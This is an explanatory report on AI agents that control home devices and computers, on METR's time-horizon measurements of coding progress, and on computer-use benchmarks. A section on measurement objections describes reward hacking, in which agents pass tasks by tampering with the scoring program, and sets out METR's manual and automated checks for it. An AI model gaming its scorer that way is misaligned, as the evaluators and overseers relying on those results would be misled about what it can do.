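# AI that writes code and controls connected devices: how fast it is improving and how soon it may enter everyday life

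## How does an AI system write code and operate a connected device?

A connected device is an object that accepts commands over a network. Examples include phones, laptops, and many lamps, thermostats, door locks and dishwashers. People have mostly controlled them through apps, remote controls and voice assistants with a limited set of commands. Companies and hobbyists now also control them with large language models. These AI systems are trained on text, and often on images and sound, and they produce text, code or commands. The same model can write software and control devices because a computer program and an instruction to a lamp are both text.

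A language model produces its output in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Software uses those scores to pick one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again to get the next.

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured command such as "set thermostat to 20 degrees", which a surrounding program carries out. That program usually works through an API, a set of commands that lets software read or control another program or a device. The program then adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next step. A model running in this loop is called an agent. Hydari and Iqbal describe each round as starting from the current state (the goal, the conversation,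 the available tools and outside conditions), which leads to an output. The program interprets that output as an action, and the resulting observation updates the state.

A coding agent runs the same loop with different tools. It opens files, edits them and runs the program. If the program crashes, the agent uses the error message as its observation and starts the next round from there.

### One request from start to finish

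*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated home in which agents have 17 tools for handling requests like "turn on the hall light when the dishwasher finishes".

The agent first calls a tool that lists the rooms, since this home may have a "hallway" or an "entrance" and no "hall". A second tool lists the devices in a room with their exact identifiers. If the hall has two lights, the agent has to choose one or ask the user. It then reads the dishwasher's state, which includes a countdown of the time left in the cycle. Suppose the countdown stands at 42 minutes and another tool gives the time as 18:10. The cycle should end at 18:52, and the agent schedules a command for that moment. In simplified form the tool call looks like this:

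```
{"action": "schedule_workflow",
 "start_time": "18:52:00",
 "steps": [{"device": "hall_light_1", "cluster": "OnOff", "command": "On"}]}
```

The simulator confirms that it has registered the plan. It does not test whether the command will work, and if the command fails at 18:52, the agent receives no error. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because real home platforms have the same limitation, as conditions can change between scheduling and execution. Agents can recover more easily from errors in immediate commands. Across four models, over 40% of the successful episodes with explicit, immediate commands included an invalid call that the agent corrected after reading the error message.

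That leaves the final check to the agent, which can read the light's state at 18:53. Agents did this badly. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to review its scheduled plans before and after they ran, it corrected 5 of the 27 requests of this type that it had failed.

The plan itself is also flawed, because the agent scheduled the light for a predicted time. If someone opens the dishwasher mid-cycle and pauses it, the light still comes on at 18:52.

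### Three ways to control a device

In the walk-through, the agent sent commands directly through an API. Some devices have no API that an agent can reach, only the manufacturer's phone app, so the agent has to operate the app's screen. Software sends the model an image of the screen, the model returns an action such as a tap at a certain point, and the software performs the action and sends a new image.

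A third option is to have the model write a routine, a stored rule that the home platform runs without the model once the user has saved it. The dishwasher rule would switch on the hall light when the machine's state changes from running to stopped. Because the rule waits for that change, it still works if the cycle is paused. Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* describes a product of this kind, in which the user types a description and the app drafts a routine for the user to edit and save.

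| | Direct commands | Screen operation | Stored routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Several model calls per request; GPT-4.1 averaged 23 seconds on explicit commands in SimuHome | At least one model call for each look at the screen, so usually slower | Slow to write, then nearly immediate |
| Cost | Model use on every request | Model use on every request, with images to process | Model use once, when writing the rule |
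| Repeatability | Steps can differ between runs | Steps can differ, and a redesigned app can break them | Same trigger, same action |
| When something goes wrong | An error message often allows a second attempt; scheduled commands can fail silently | A tap can hit the wrong button, and only the next image reveals it | The mistake recurs until someone edits the rule |

The routine does better on most rows of the table, but it only suits requests that someone can state in advance. A remark like "It feels stuffy in here" has to be interpreted on the spot. A routine can also contain a mistake that takes weeks to show up, for instance if its author forgot that the dishwasher runs at night. Its advantage is that a person can read it before it runs.

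The delay matters more for some requests than for others. On requests tied to the end of an appliance's cycle, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 46% of cases and took 29 seconds on average. GPT-5.1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it acts, succeeded in 72% and took 135 seconds. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are dated, but extra reasoning still takes more tokens and time. A two-minute wait doesn't matter when a dishwasher has 42 minutes left, but it is too long for turning on a light.

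These methods can also be combined. *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), a post from the open-source home platform Home Assistant, includes a routine that sends a camera image of a chicken coop to a model every five minutes and asks for the number of birds. The routine sets when the model runs and requires a number in reply, so only the count depends on the model.

### What Matter and MCP standardise

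To do any of this, the agent must be able to find out what a device is and which commands it accepts. Without a standard, each manufacturer provides this information in its own format. Matter, an industry standard first released in November 2022, defines a common format.

Matter describes a device as a hierarchy. A device has one or more endpoints, which are its separately controllable parts, such as the individual sockets of a power strip. Each endpoint has clusters, which group related functions. The Matter Handbook's *Device Data Model* gives the example of a smart plug's on/off cluster. A cluster holds attributes, which are states to read, such as a dishwasher's countdown, and commands, which are actions to perform, such as a light's "On". According to the Matter Handbook, the specification also sets which clusters each type of device must have, so software can expect the same basic controls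 from lamps of different brands.

Matter gives a device a vocabulary of commands, but it does not interpret what a user means. It has no entry for "cosy", or for which of two lamps a user has in mind. Its coverage has also grown piecemeal, with appliances added in version 1.2 in October 2023 and cameras in version 1.5 in November 2025. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry body behind Matter, announced the current version, 1.6, in June 2026. In *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, it says that manufacturers and platforms will add features on their own timelines, so a lamp on sale may lack a function that is in the specification.

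Before version 1.6, a thermostat might simply carry out whatever command arrived. A controller can now send it a suggestion with a time limit, which the thermostat checks against the user's preferences and any recent manual change. If the thermostat does not follow the suggestion, it returns a reason in a standard format. This gives an agent the kind of feedback that the scheduled light command lacked.

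The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers a different connection, between the model and its tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Before a common format existed, a developer who wanted five AI applications to work with a home platform might have had to write five connectors. With MCP, the platform runs one server that lists its tools, and any compatible application can call them. The Model Context Protocol specification calls the AI application the host. The host contains a client that exchanges messages with the server. Home Assistant can act as a server, offering the home's devices to an outside model, or as a client, giving its own assistant access to outside tools such as a to-do list.

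MCP carries the name of a tool and its arguments, but it does not define what a lamp is. Whoever builds the server decides what the tool does. So a single request may pass through both standards, with MCP between the model and the home platform and Matter between the platform and the lamp.

MCP does not guarantee that a call is safe or that the user wanted it. The specification requires hosts to get the user's consent before they invoke any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. It also warns developers not to trust a tool's description of its behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. A tools page for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves each application to decide how to provide that option. The same version makes confirmation easier to build. According to the Model Context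 Protocol (2026) release announcement, a server can answer a call with a request for more input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. A lock could use this to require the user's confirmation before it opens.

### Why the same request can get different answers

Older voice assistants matched what they heard to a fixed list of commands. Home Assistant still has one, named Assist, which recognises a predetermined set of commands, mostly for home control. Speech recognition could mishear a phrase such as "Turn on the kitchen light", but the same recognised words always triggered the same action. Users had to learn the phrases. Amazon tells customers in *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, a help page for its newer assistant, that they no longer have to memorise commands or device names.

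A language model has no such list, and most of the variation in its answers comes from the way software picks each token. It first turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the top candidate. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal with four candidates, the top candidate has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. At a temperature of 1, the software in this example picks another candidate more than a third of the time.

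In a conversation this may change a word, but in an agent it can change the action, because a tool call also consists of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent that looks up an order in one run and escalates the complaint to a human in another. The agent then receives different observations in each run, and the runs diverge further. Some differences may not affect the result, such as whether an agent reads the dishwasher's state before or after finding the light.

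Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the top-scoring token, which reduces the variation but does not remove it. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

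The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In the researchers' example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the problem in deployed systems and in code generation.

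An agent that always gave the same output for the same input would still not be predictable in everyday use, because the home and the conversation the model receives as input both change between requests. A user who says "hall lamp" on Monday and "the light by the door" on Tuesday has given the model two different inputs. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a reviewer at The Verge whom Tangermann quotes in Futurism, argues that people want home controls to be predictable and that language models are not designed for that.

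Home Assistant's default setup is a compromise in which Assist tries each request first and passes only those it cannot match to the language model. Assist handles "Turn on the kitchen light" quickly and the same way each time, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" goes to the model.

### Capability, reliability and use

Claims about the progress of such agents often mix up three quantities. One is capability, meaning what the best model can do in a test. GPT-5.1's 72% measures capability under favourable conditions. The agent received requests as written text, two graduate students had corrected any request that did not match its goal, and the simulator left out the network security and device pairing that real homes require.

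Reliability is how often a product does what its owner asks over weeks of ordinary use, including when the wireless signal is patchy or someone has switched a lamp off at the wall. The company may also run a smaller and cheaper model than the one with the best test score. An assistant that handles 95% of requests correctly and receives five a day will fail about once every four days. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Consumer Reports found the controls of Amazon's newer assistant still buggy, at a time when models could already do well on simple device commands in simulation.

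Published figures often don't measure how many people rely on a technology. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, but developers and their automated systems download these kits, some of them repeatedly. Google lists its new home voice assistant as available in early access in 20 countries, but that doesn't show how many households have signed up.

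## How fast has AI become better at writing code?

Developers usually compare coding systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how fast models improve over several years, because early models score close to zero, later ones score close to 100%, and nobody can say whether the step from 40% to 50% was as large as the step from 80% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different measure called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. The paper came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and has since extended the results to newer models. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople have reposted the resulting chart so often that many call it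 "the METR graph", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

### Measuring a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. If several people succeed at a task, METR defines its length as the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with results that software can check. The shortest take about a second. A typical long one is debugging a complex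 system in which each repair exposes another fault.

Agents then attempt every task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model separately, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the same equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

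t_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets equals 1/4. METR also gives less weight to similar tasks, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take human experts, not how long an agent can work unattended, though people often misread it that way. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than the experts, so a two-hour task may take one of them well under an hour. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The human times are for people new to the code, such as a new hire or freelancer. A developer who knows the project might need far less time.

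### Why the horizon shrinks at higher reliability

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. METR originally estimated its horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) quoted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures determine the whole curve. Dividing 25 by 137 gives 0.18, which must equal (1/4)^(1/β), so 1/β is about 1.23. For 99% success, 1/99 replaces 1/4, and the horizon is 137 × (1/99)^1.23, or about half a minute.

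| Success rate | Task length on GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | just under 4 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The lower rows are calculated rather than measured, and METR's tasks cannot confirm the last of them. In a METR post replying to critics, one of the paper's main authors, giving his own view, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. The current set has fewer than that across all lengths combined. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

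The logistic curve also fits very easy tasks poorly. Agents occasionally fail tasks for which the formula predicts near-certain success, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. To measure the effect, METR altered the record of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so changing the results on easy tasks shifts the whole curve.

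METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends look much alike. That may well be right, but there are no measurements at the level of reliability a household would need if it wanted an agent to carry out 99 commands in 100.

### From two seconds to twelve hours

The 50% horizons below run from 2019 to early 2026. The first three come from the original 2025 version of the measurement and the next five from its January 2026 revision. Only the last includes a March 2026 correction, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

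| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
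| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. A steady exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

The January 2026 revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Over the whole period, the doubling time stayed at about seven months. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days, a little over four months, on the new ones. Part of that drop came from revised estimates for existing models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR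 thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

METR corrected its estimates on 3 March. It had been fitting its curves with an unintended penalty on steep slopes, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The corrected figure still depends heavily on a few tasks. When METR excluded the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four public optimisation tasks account for most of the difference. Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of its attempts at each of them, while Opus 4.5 had passed at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the optimisation tasks.

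By then the test was running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the wide interval for Opus 4.6. Cotra, a METR researcher, did not take the 12 hours literally, and reported that the set contained 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that passes nearly everything could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the results would not show which.

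In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace a horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months. Earlier that month, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results a computer can check. It based this mainly on one optimisation task and on information from Anthropic.

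### What other coding tests show

Other benchmarks have stopped being useful in the same way. For years the standard one was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a real bug in an open-source project and the project's own tests check the fix. In August 2025 the best models scored about 75%. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Scores on such a benchmark can rise because models have memorized solutions, or stay flat because the tests are faulty.

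Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the project's conventions. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 49.1%. The leading models therefore still have a good deal of room to improve on this test, though they have little left on SWE-bench, which checks only whether code works.

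Epoch AI, a research group, tracks progress more broadly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high and ahead of that trend. This supports METR's finding that progress has been fast, but nobody can convert index points into doublings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, the way each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warmth. Any claim that progress has sped up therefore depends on the unit.

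Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It did not find the same speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test without access to external tools, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

### Where nobody can check the answer automatically

Epoch attributes this pattern to how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. The method suits programming and mathematics because software can score thousands of attempts. It is much harder to apply to a question such as which research project to start next, because the answer may take months to arrive and experts may still disagree about it.

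METR included work of this sort in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings show improvement but don't provide a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

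AI companies' own work shows similar results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents affect its research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Some of the weakest results came from programming itself, which is a reason not to treat "coding" as one skill.

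Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to attack the whole trend. Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compares them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At 80% success, for the same models, the converted figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extending METR's chart would suggest.

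The comparison is weaker than it looks, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which was converted from another scale. The 80% level also magnifies any difference in task quality. If more than a fifth of the jobs that staff give agents are impossible as stated, no agent can reach 80% at any length, just as a few broken tasks would make a 99% horizon unreachable. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to the argument. Still, an agent that completes almost half of the jobs lasting several hours but fails one in five that take 15 minutes falls far short of what people imagine when they hear of a day-long time horizon.

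Epoch tested six leading models on its own staff's work, with people grading the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so letting them grade one another is risky.

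METR's staff largely accept this criticism. The paper found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The author who replied to critics for METR added that companies can train on any task that software can grade. A test that doesn't overstate the models' ability would therefore have to be more realistic than the companies' training material, and such a test is hard to build. The same author could not explain why, on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance jobs, a job's price had no relation to a model's chance of completing it. If longer jobs pay more, METR's theory implies that the expensive ones should be harder.

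### Do programmers finish sooner?

An AI agent with a long time horizon does not necessarily save people time. The user still has to write the request, wait for the agent, check its work and fix its mistakes, and a more capable agent may make mistakes that take longer to fix. METR has tried to measure the net effect by studying people at work.

METR first found, surprisingly, that AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The best models of that period had time horizons of one to two hours, so agents could already complete substantial tasks alone on METR's tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an update to the slowdown research and a separate attempt to estimate time savings from records of coding agents' sessions.

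In the newest trial, a pilot published on 30 November as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR asked every participant to make the same training script run faster. It randomly assigned each person to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

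That is a large gain from changing the model alone. It cannot show that the 19% slowdown has reversed, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI and a script's running time is among the easiest results to check. The task also resembles the optimisation problems on which Opus 4.6 had already done unusually well.

Evidence from whole companies is harder to examine. According to Newsroom America, METR reported earlier in November, in a heavily redacted study, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much of the speedup comes from writing code faster and how much from better research.

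### Guessed times, failed attempts and cheating

Some objections concern how task length is measured. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 set, and its researchers estimated the length of the rest. When METR compared such estimates with later timings, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Individual people's times also varied, with 80% within a factor of three of the true length.

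Because of this kind of noise, the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, since a task is more likely to be labeled as one of the longest if someone has overestimated its length. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. A cruder test, in which METR treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, cut the horizons by 10 to 15%.

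METR's decision to drop the attempts in which a person failed, by contrast, lowers its time horizons. METR drops them on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but a failure after six hours may still mean that the task takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the failures included, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

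An agent can also sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it, which is known as reward hacking. METR searches the records of each run for cheating by hand and with language models and keywords, and several people review anything suspicious before METR settles the score. In January 2026 it also rewrote or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. These checks make the published horizons more reliable than automatic scoring alone would, but cheating that neither the software nor the reviewers notice still counts as a success.

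### Which part of the trend is secure

These objections affect the horizon of any one model far more than the pace of improvement. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. Only errors that grow with the length of the task can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

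The recent acceleration is much more sensitive to bad estimates of long tasks than the long-run trend is, a point that Tom Cunningham of METR has also raised with colleagues. A rough calculation shows the difference. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Opus 4.6's of 12 hours are seven years and about 14.4 doublings apart, which is one doubling every 5.8 months. If METR had overstated the long tasks so badly that Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours, the doubling time would be 6.3 months. Over the single year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the same mistake would change the doubling time from 3.3 months to 4.6. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a related bias that can't be checked with the published data.

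Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

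This does not undo the case for acceleration, because the fastest growth came outside the easy stretch. Models took almost two years, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to go from 3.5 minutes to an hour, and much of that growth was in the range that Fithian found nearly flat. They then went from one hour to about twelve in a year. Measured by difficulty for AI, the speed-up since early 2025 may be larger than METR's chart suggests.

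On self-contained software tasks with checkable results, AI's time horizon has doubled at least every seven months or so, a finding about as well established as anything in the measurement of AI. The recent doubling time is probably near four months. The November update agrees with that estimate, but it rests on fewer and less certain tasks. Estimates for particular models are much less reliable. The METR author who answered the critics admitted having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. When METR applied the same method to operating a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter.

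## How well can AI operate computers and phones through the screen?

Screen operation lets an agent use apps that don't offer it an API, such as the app for a cheap lamp or a car park. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) therefore presents it as a possible general-purpose way to run existing software. But models were bad at it for years.

### One step, and where it goes wrong

Suppose a user wants a lamp dimmed to 30% and only the manufacturer's app can do it. The model receives the request, a screenshot of the phone and a record of earlier steps. It chooses to open the lamp's page, finds the right icon and writes a command such as "click" with two coordinates. After the tap, it checks a new screenshot to see whether the page has opened, then plans the next step. Besides clicking, Alibaba's agent can type, drag, press and hold, go back, wait, ask the user a question or end the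 task.

The model can misread the image, for instance by taking a greyed-out button for a working one, or choose the right button but click in the wrong place. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined in early agents to inaccurate mouse clicks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Models have since become much better at aiming. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether models can locate small items in crowded professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary screens are easier. Alibaba's agent located 81.5% of the items on ScreenSpot-Pro but 97.5% on the simpler ScreenSpot-V2.

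The screen can also change between the screenshot and the tap; for example, a pop-up may cover the button. The model may then continue without checking whether the tap worked.

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that got 99% of its steps right and never recovered from a mistake would finish 74% of 30-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks. Real agents do better than this because they recover from some mistakes, though only those they notice.

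Most of the waiting comes from the model. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that planning and checking, which both require calls to a language model, took 75% to 94% of the total time. Steps also got slower as a task went on. Newer agents save time by sending several actions at once, such as filling in three fields of a form. The drawback is that they don't check the screen between those actions. In computer tasks, Alibaba's agent sends several actions at once in over 40% of its outputs.

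### Scores on short tasks

The best-known test for computers is *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual computer. When the agent finishes, a script checks the files and application settings, so the agent can use any method that produces the right result. People passed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at launch passed 12.2%. People took a median of 112 seconds per task, according to Epoch AI. In July 2025, XLANG Lab announced OSWorld-Verified, a version that fixed faulty tasks users had reported.

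*AndroidWorld* (2024) did the same for phones, with 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps. Its software grades each task by checking app databases, files and system settings, or by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. People completed 80% of the tasks, and the best agent at launch completed 30.6%.

The OSWorld-Verified rows below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results. Each row shows the best single model at that date among those that worked from screenshots, without writing code. The 2026 AndroidWorld score and the first MobileWorld score come from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), which compared three systems on both tests. MAI-UI, an earlier Alibaba model, did best of the three on AndroidWorld.

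| Test | Date | System | Success rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% | 72% |
| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | |
| OSWorld-Verified | October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | |
| OSWorld-Verified | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | |
| OSWorld-Verified | April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | |
| OSWorld-Verified | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | |
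| AndroidWorld | May 2024 | Best agent at launch | 30.6% | 80% |
| AndroidWorld | May 2026 | MAI-UI | 76.7% | |
| MobileWorld | May 2026 | MAI-UI | 39.7% | |
| MobileWorld | July 2026 | Qwen-UI-Agent | 82.1% | |

Between July 2025 and August 2026, the best single model's score rose 42 percentage points, or about 3.5 a month. The failure rate, a better guide near the top of the scale, fell from 56% to 14%, halving about every six months. One agent system that could also write code reached 90.2% in July 2026. Most of these figures come from a single run, so a gap of a point or two means little. Holo3, one of the few models with two runs, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

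The best models now beat the human score on OSWorld, but that score is easier to beat than it sounds. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found that most are simple. They are typically a small part of a larger activity and can be done in fewer than ten actions. All of them run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux that few households use. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that every task has one fixed starting point and one fixed goal, so a high score does not show whether an agent could cope with small changes to either.

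Agents' scores on phones depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) describes MobileWorld as a test with 201 tasks in 20 apps. Of these tasks, 62.2% involve more than one app, for example finding an address in a message and using it in another app. In AndroidWorld the share is 9.5%. MAI-UI's score on MobileWorld was roughly half its score on AndroidWorld, and another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, dropped from 63.7% on AndroidWorld to 12.8% on MobileWorld. Only two months later, Alibaba reported 82.1% for Qwen-UI-Agent on the 117 MobileWorld tasks that use only the screen, compared with 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

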